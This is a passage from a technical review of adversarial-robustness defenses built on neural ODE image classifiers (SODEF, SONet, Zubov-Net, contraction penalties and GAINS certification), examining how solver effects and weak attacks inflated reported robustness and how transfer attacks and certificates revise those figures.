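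Convergence itself may be part of the reason. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the extractor contains the factor ∂z(T)/∂z(0), which measures how much a change in the starting state affects the state at time T. SODEF trains this factor to be small, and in the worked example it is at most about 0.7% in the directions of the eigenvectors. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can still work if the gradient shrinks uniformly, but errors in the numerical solution can outweigh a gradient this small. The gradient also gives little information about where the region of attraction ends, so the loss can look flat even when the boundary is close.

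The most striking claim is for a CIFAR-100 network without adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 4.87% with T = 5 to 79.10% with T = 10. For a given f, a longer integration time brings states closer to their equilibria but does not enlarge any region of attraction, so it could help states that were still moving toward the right equilibrium at T = 5. But it would also weaken the gradients further. In the worked example, the slower mode's factor falls from 0.7% to about 0.005%. A direct attack cannot easily distinguish between these explanations. A simple check would be to test the T = 10 model on the perturbations that fooled the T = 5 model.

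### Transferring the failed perturbations

Kang and colleagues ran a transfer attack on the TRADES version of SODEF. They used AutoAttack to compute perturbations on the original TRADES network, and SODEF classified 61.94% of the resulting images correctly. This is higher than its 57.76% accuracy under direct attack and seems to confirm the gain.

But AutoAttack distorts this result too, because by default it returns the original image unless it changes a correct answer. The TRADES network's accuracy fell from 85.48% to 53.69%, so AutoAttack changed the answer on only about 32% of the images, and the other 68% reached SODEF unperturbed. SODEF's accuracy under attack was about 8 points higher than the TRADES network's, so it corrected roughly a quarter of the successful attacks. AutoAttack also does not try to raise the confidence of a wrong answer once it finds one, so many of these images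 may have been as easy to correct as the CW examples in CLC's tests.

Croce and colleagues used the published SODEF model, with T = 5, and changed what they transferred. They ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 iterations with three kinds of loss, starting from every clean image, and kept the perturbations that raised the loss most, whether or not these had fooled the network. The attack counted as successful if any of them fooled SODEF. On 1,000 test images, the accuracies were:

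| Budget | TRADES network, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The gain of 7 or 8 points disappears once the attacker transfers actual perturbations. SODEF's deficits of 1.7 and 0.9 points correspond to 17 and 9 images, which are too few to be strong evidence that the ODE layer does harm, but the results do rule out the large improvement in the original table. The attack chose its perturbations without using SODEF's gradients or outputs, so the SODEF figures are upper bounds that a direct attack could lower.

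High-loss perturbations transfer well, probably because SODEF uses the same frozen extractor as the TRADES network. A perturbation that keeps raising the loss tends to push the features deep into another class's region of the feature space. The ODE then starts in the wrong region of attraction and settles there.

The result for a larger model is worse. On their code page, Kang and colleagues report adding SODEF to a WideResNet-70-16, an adversarially trained network that was the strongest static model of 2021. Accuracy under AutoAttack reportedly rose from 66.58% to 71.28%, and clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73%. Transferred APGD reduced the defended model's accuracy to 65.02%. When an image counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under both this attack and AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 64.20%, against 66.56% for the network without SODEF.

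RobustBench lists both SODEF's AutoAttack accuracy and its best known robust accuracy. In April 2026, SODEF ranked 16th on CIFAR-10 by best known robust accuracy, five places below the network it was built on. It would have ranked fifth by AutoAttack accuracy alone.

### Evidence since the re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues did not test the CIFAR-100 model's jump from 4.87% to 79.10%. Given how the CIFAR-10 claims fared, that jump is weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with transferred, high-loss perturbations.

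Croce and colleagues thank the researchers whose defenses they examined for answering questions, so SODEF's creators knew of the re-evaluation, or at least of the work behind it. In September 2025, the SODEF code page still listed 57.76% and 71.28%, with no response to the lower figures.

Later papers often include SODEF as a baseline, but they do not always retest it. Li and colleagues say they reimplemented their baselines, yet their accuracies for SODEF under PGD, 55.59% on CIFAR-10 and 45.25% on MNIST, match those in the original paper to the second decimal. They report a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, while the original paper used 0.1. An independent run at a third of the budget would be unlikely to produce the same accuracy, so they probably took the figures from the original paper.

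Luo and colleagues retrained SODEF with an 18-layer residual network as the extractor and T = 1. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over five white-box attacks and two ℓ∞ budgets, was 47.14%, compared with 40.26% for the residual network alone. The attacks were too weak for this difference to be strong evidence that SODEF is more robust. The residual network alone, which had no adversarial training, kept 50.43% accuracy under ten-step APGD at 8/255 and 50.23% at twice that budget, where an effective attack should reduce accuracy to nearly zero. One-step FGSM also reduced accuracy more than ten-step PGD did, to 39.66% compared with 52.48%.

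The tests with random corruptions are more informative because they do not depend on an attacker finding the right direction. Across eight kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and changes in brightness, SODEF raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy from 73.67% to 77.48%, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point. On three other datasets, it gained 2.9 to 4.0 points. A flow that damps deviations may well help against untargeted disturbances, but these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from the stability constraints.

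## Other stabilized neural ODEs: solver effects, certificates and tests

Yan and colleagues proposed TisODE in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020). It was an early attempt to stabilize a neural ODE by penalizing differences between neighbouring trajectories during training. Huang, Yu and colleagues call TisODE weak under PGD attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020). They propose SONet, which builds stability into the architecture.

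### A network that is stable by design

Each SONet block evolves two linked states:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sigma(Wx-\gamma z),\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(-W^{\top}z-\gamma x).$$

The state x starts as the block's input, and the final value of z is the block's output. The activation function σ is strictly increasing, and γ is a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the weights of the combined system form a skew-symmetric matrix, so the pair (x, z) rotates and keeps its length. This is the third case in Haber and Ruthotto's toy example, where a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks.

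Huang and colleagues state a theorem that small input changes stay small however long the integration lasts. But the last step of their proof bounds the length of a single state, when the theorem needs a bound on the distance between two states, and even the bound on length can fail. For example, with σ = tanh, W = 1 and negligible damping, the state x = 1, z = 2 moves at a rate of about (−0.96, 0.76), which increases its length. The experiments set γ to zero, although the theorem requires it to be positive.

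SONet uses these blocks throughout a 10-layer residual network, while a variant called SOBlock replaces only the first layer. Neither used adversarial training. The table compares their CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, with that of a 10-layer residual network trained with TRADES. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
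| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates an attack direction from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images. It is the weakest attack on the TRADES network, as expected given its limited information. But it lowers SOBlock's accuracy 51 points further than 20-step PGD does, so the PGD result is weak evidence of SOBlock's robustness.

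### How the solver might mislead an attacker

Huang and colleagues trace the false result to the numerical solver. Their default, Dopri5, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order solution for every step. The difference between them, scaled by the chosen tolerance, gives an error estimate err. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step, and otherwise it repeats the step with a smaller one. The new step size is

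$$h_{\text{new}}=h\cdot s\cdot \mathrm{err}^{-1/5},$$

where s is a safety factor such as 0.9, and the solver also limits how much h can change at once. An error estimate of 32 shrinks the step to 0.45h, while an estimate of 1/32 lets it grow to 1.8h.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues put SOBlock's first layer into a wider, 34-layer network and varied the solver. They did the same with an ordinary neural ODE that lacks the skew-symmetric weights. These are the accuracies under PGD, in percent:

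| Solver | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | Ordinary ODE, 20 steps | Ordinary ODE, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

The apparent robustness depends on the adaptive solver, and some of it appears even without the stable design. The proposed explanation is that an adaptive solver's steps depend on the input, so each time PGD changes the image, the steps and the gradients shift. In one run with tolerance 0.1, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations. With tolerance 0.001, it moved only from 0.097 to 0.094.

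The fixed-step solver in this experiment probably crossed the whole interval in a single step, because the step size was 1 and the listed runs integrate from 0 to 1. Euler's method also makes a stable rotation unstable. For an eigenvalue iω, a step of size 1 multiplies a deviation by √(1 + ω²), which is always more than 1. A fixed-step solver with many small steps would have been a fairer comparison.

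Shifting steps are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold should make the solution almost independent of the steps, yet SOBlock still kept 63.87% accuracy. The CW attack reduced the smaller SOBlock network's accuracy to 0% using gradients that pass through the same kind of solver. The main difference is that CW's loss compares class scores directly, whereas PGD used cross-entropy, whose gradient can almost vanish when a network is very confident. Running PGD with CW's loss would help to separate the effect of the loss from that of the shifting steps. The CW and SPSA results refute the robustness claim, though the cause of the apparent robustness remains uncertain.

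SODEF's published model uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver too, so a similar effect may have contributed to its misleading results under direct attack.

### Nine defenses and a list of tests

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine adaptive test-time defenses, including SODEF and CLC. Five of the nine started from adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, four of these five lowered robust accuracy by between 1.0 and 5.5 points relative to their underlying networks, and the fifth made no difference. The fifth defense moves each image in whichever direction raises the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, which flattens the loss an attacker sees but cannot correct a wrong prediction.

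The other four defenses raised accuracy above that of a network with little or no robustness. Three gained less than six points. The fourth, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but inference took 176 times as long, and adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy.

One defense did help on a different dataset, SVHN (photographs of street numbers), raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 25.0%. However, the starting network was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training gives more than 40% robust accuracy on SVHN.

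They recommend that evaluators do the following:

- Transfer perturbations, including failed ones, from the underlying network and from other models.
- Run black-box attacks, such as Square and the label-only attack RayS, on the network with and without the defense.
- Attack the complete defense with APGD, using several losses and restarts.
- Try BPDA with different substitutes if gradients vanish or do not exist.
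- Average gradients over many runs if the defense is random, or fix the random seed.
- Design an attack for the particular defense and check that it beats the generic ones.

The noise-removing defense shows why the choice of gradient matters. Its original evaluation used BPDA and reported 69.71% accuracy, although the procedure was differentiable. An attack using exact gradients, averaged over 200 random runs per step, reduced accuracy to 33.7%. For two other defenses, the original adaptive attack was weaker than the non-adaptive one, which suggests a badly designed attack rather than a strong defense.

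### Zubov-Net

Luo and colleagues objected that SODEF attaches an equilibrium to each image rather than a region to each class, and developed Zubov-Net as an alternative. It gives each class i an equilibrium and a function W_i that is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it. The model predicts the class with the smallest W_i at the end of the flow, so the same functions describe both the stable regions and the classification.

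The method relies on Zubov's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the states with W < 1 are exactly the region of attraction if, along the flow,

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\Phi(z)\,(1-W),$$

where Φ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. For example, the equation dz/dt = −z + z³ has a stable equilibrium at 0. If W = z², then dW/dt = −2z²(1 − z²), which has the required form with Φ = 2z². The region of attraction is therefore the interval from −1 to 1. Zubov-Net penalizes violations of this equation during training, and another term pushes the regions of different classes apart. This addresses what SODEF leaves open, namely where each region ends.

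Zubov-Net's CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged 57.12% over five white-box attacks and two budgets, ten points above SODEF's. But in the same comparison, an undefended ResNet-18 kept more than 50% accuracy under PGD and APGD, even at 16/255.

Another attack, BIM, is essentially PGD without a random starting point, so the two should give similar results. On the same ResNet-18, BIM did nine points worse than PGD at 8/255 and twelve points better at 16/255, so at least one of the attacks was probably set up badly.

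Luo and colleagues also ran stronger tests, all at 16/255, twice the usual budget. Zubov-Net's accuracy was 6.84% under AutoAttack, 24.91% under Square and 23.11% under a transfer attack called VNI. Two other stability-based networks did worse under all three attacks, with 3.31% and 4.32% under AutoAttack. Zubov-Net may therefore be slightly more robust than those two, but the comparison omits SODEF and the undefended ResNet-18.

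The same tests show how weak the white-box attacks were. At 16/255, Zubov-Net kept 57.81% accuracy under ten-step APGD but only 6.84% under AutoAttack, which includes longer runs of APGD. Square, which uses no gradients, also lowered accuracy by 33 points more than APGD did. Luo and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a strong adaptive attack, but it was not designed for Zubov-Net, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than 6.84%.

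With TRADES training added, Zubov-Net reached 25.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.13% for the best adversarially trained network without Zubov-Net. The 0.68-point difference could easily come from chance variation between training runs. Nearly all of the combined method's robustness came from adversarial training.

Replacing the adaptive solver with fixed steps of 0.1 lowered Zubov-Net's average accuracy under corruptions and attacks only from 67.05% to between 65.30% and 65.67%. Solver effects therefore do not explain its high scores, or those of the ResNet-18, which has no solver. In another experiment, a modified penalty roughly doubled the flow's attraction to its equilibria, by the measure used in training. Average accuracy fell from 65.72% to 64.33%, with lower accuracy under every corruption and attack tested. The attacks were weak, but the corruption results also give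 no sign that stronger attraction helps.

### Shrinking perturbations at every moment

Asymptotic stability describes what happens eventually, while a classifier reads the state at a fixed time. Take a linear system with the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are −1, so every deviation eventually vanishes. But a deviation of (0, 1) becomes e^(−t)(10t, 1), whose length grows from 1 at t = 0 to 3.7 at t = 1. An attacker could exploit this temporary growth.

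Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, raise this objection against SONet and require contraction instead. In a contractive system, any two solutions approach each other from the start:

$$\|\hat{x}_t-x_t\|\le e^{-\rho t}\,\|\hat{x}_0-x_0\|,\qquad \rho>0.$$

The system is contractive if all eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ are sufficiently negative, where J is the Jacobian. In the example, one eigenvalue is 8, so the system is not contractive. Computing Jacobians throughout training takes a lot of computation, so Zakwan and colleagues derive a penalty that uses only the weights, or the filters of a convolutional layer. The penalty encourages negative diagonal weights that outweigh the others, much like SODEF's diagonal dominance.

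On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small grey images of clothing), the method raised average accuracy over an ordinary neural ODE by up to 30% under adversarial attacks and by up to 34% under random noise. Both datasets are easy, and a comparison with an undefended model doesn't show how the method would compare with adversarial training.

Contraction alone does not guarantee better robustness because it also brings the classes closer together. Suppose two classes are 10 units apart and a perturbation has length 1. If the flow shrinks every distance by a factor of ten, the classes end up 1 unit apart and the perturbation has length 0.1. The final layer can undo this by multiplying everything by ten, so the attack is as effective as before. A flow improves robustness only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the distances between classes.

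Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, observed this kind of compensation directly. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which the most sensitive direction stretches:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac1T\ln\left\|\frac{\partial x(T)}{\partial x(0)}\right\|_2.$$

With an exponent of 0.5, a tiny perturbation grows about 148-fold over a time of 10. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the exponents were largest along the decision boundary, where the flow has to separate the classes.

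Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalized exponents above 0.05 during training. When the penalty covered the whole time interval, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the classification barely changed because the final linear layer compensated. When it covered only the first 2 of 10 time units, the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened. Kuehn and Wöhrer consider this an improvement in robustness because attacks that land in the band may be easier to detect. A wider band makes mistakes less confident, but an attack still succeeds if it crosses the boundary, which may be no farther from the data than before.

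### Certificates

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under a given attack is an upper bound.

Luo and colleagues derive a certified radius for Zubov-Net from its stable regions:

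$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-W_y(h(x))}{L_h L_W}.$$

Here h is the feature extractor, y is the correct class, and L_h and L_W bound how strongly h and W_y can amplify a change. The proof requires Zubov's equation to hold exactly throughout each region, but in training the loss that penalizes violations of it levelled off at about 0.03.

Zero is unattainable with this design. Zubov-Net sets W_i = 1 − exp(−V_i), where V_i is a finite function built from a neural network, so W_i is below 1 everywhere and the prescribed region of every class is the entire state space. A perfect fit would require each state to flow to the equilibria of all classes at once. The radius may still be a useful guide for training, but it does not certify any image.

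Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues base their method *FI-ODE* (2022) on forward invariance, which means that a state that starts in a given region never leaves it. If the whole region belongs to the correct class, no perturbation that keeps the starting state inside it can change the answer. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, describe FI-ODE as a sampling-based method that uses Lyapunov functions. A proof based on samples also needs a bound on how quickly the stability condition can change between them, because the condition could otherwise fail at points that weren't sampled.

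Zeqiri and colleagues developed GAINS, which certifies images without relying on stability. It calculates a range that contains every value each neuron could take for any allowed input. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 1.2 and b between 0.5 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.4 and 1.9. GAINS carries such ranges through the network, along with tighter linear bounds, and certifies an image if the correct class's score must exceed all others.

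An adaptive solver makes this difficult because slightly different inputs can lead to any of infinitely many step sizes. GAINS therefore uses a modified solver that can only multiply the step by a fixed whole number, divide it by that number or leave it unchanged. If the range of possible error estimates allows more than one of these choices, GAINS follows all of them. For example, with a first step of 1/2 and a factor of 2, it might have to consider both accepting the step and retrying with a step of 1/4.

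The number of paths would still grow exponentially with the integration time, so GAINS merges paths that reach the same time with the same step size and keeps a range wide enough to cover them all. The number of solver steps it must analyse then grows only slightly faster than the square of the integration time.

Zeqiri and colleagues trained small networks with these bounds and tested them on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs. Budgets are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

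| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.1 | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| MNIST | GAINS | 0.1 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | GAINS, larger training budget | 0.2 | 91.8 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAINS | 0.1 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 62.5 |

On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the GAINS network's robust accuracy on the test images must lie between 89.0% and 91.5%, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4%. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but its bounds are too loose to prove it. Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four points on MNIST and by more on Fashion-MNIST, where ordinary training gives 88.6%.

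Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver, looking for perturbations that change its sequence of steps. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, they succeeded on 98.9% of images for the network with ordinary training and 99.3% for the one with adversarial training. GAINS training reduced the success rate to 73.4%, or 65.2% with the larger training budget. Changing the steps usually does no harm by itself, since the adversarially trained network still classified 95.4% of images correctly under attack. But a proof that considers only the steps taken on the clean image would not cover what the solver does on most attacked images.

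The guarantees hold only when the network runs with the modified solver and an initial step size fixed during training, not with standard Dopri5. The certified image classifiers had two convolutional layers and one ODE layer, far smaller than the CIFAR-10 networks that CLC and SODEF were designed to protect.
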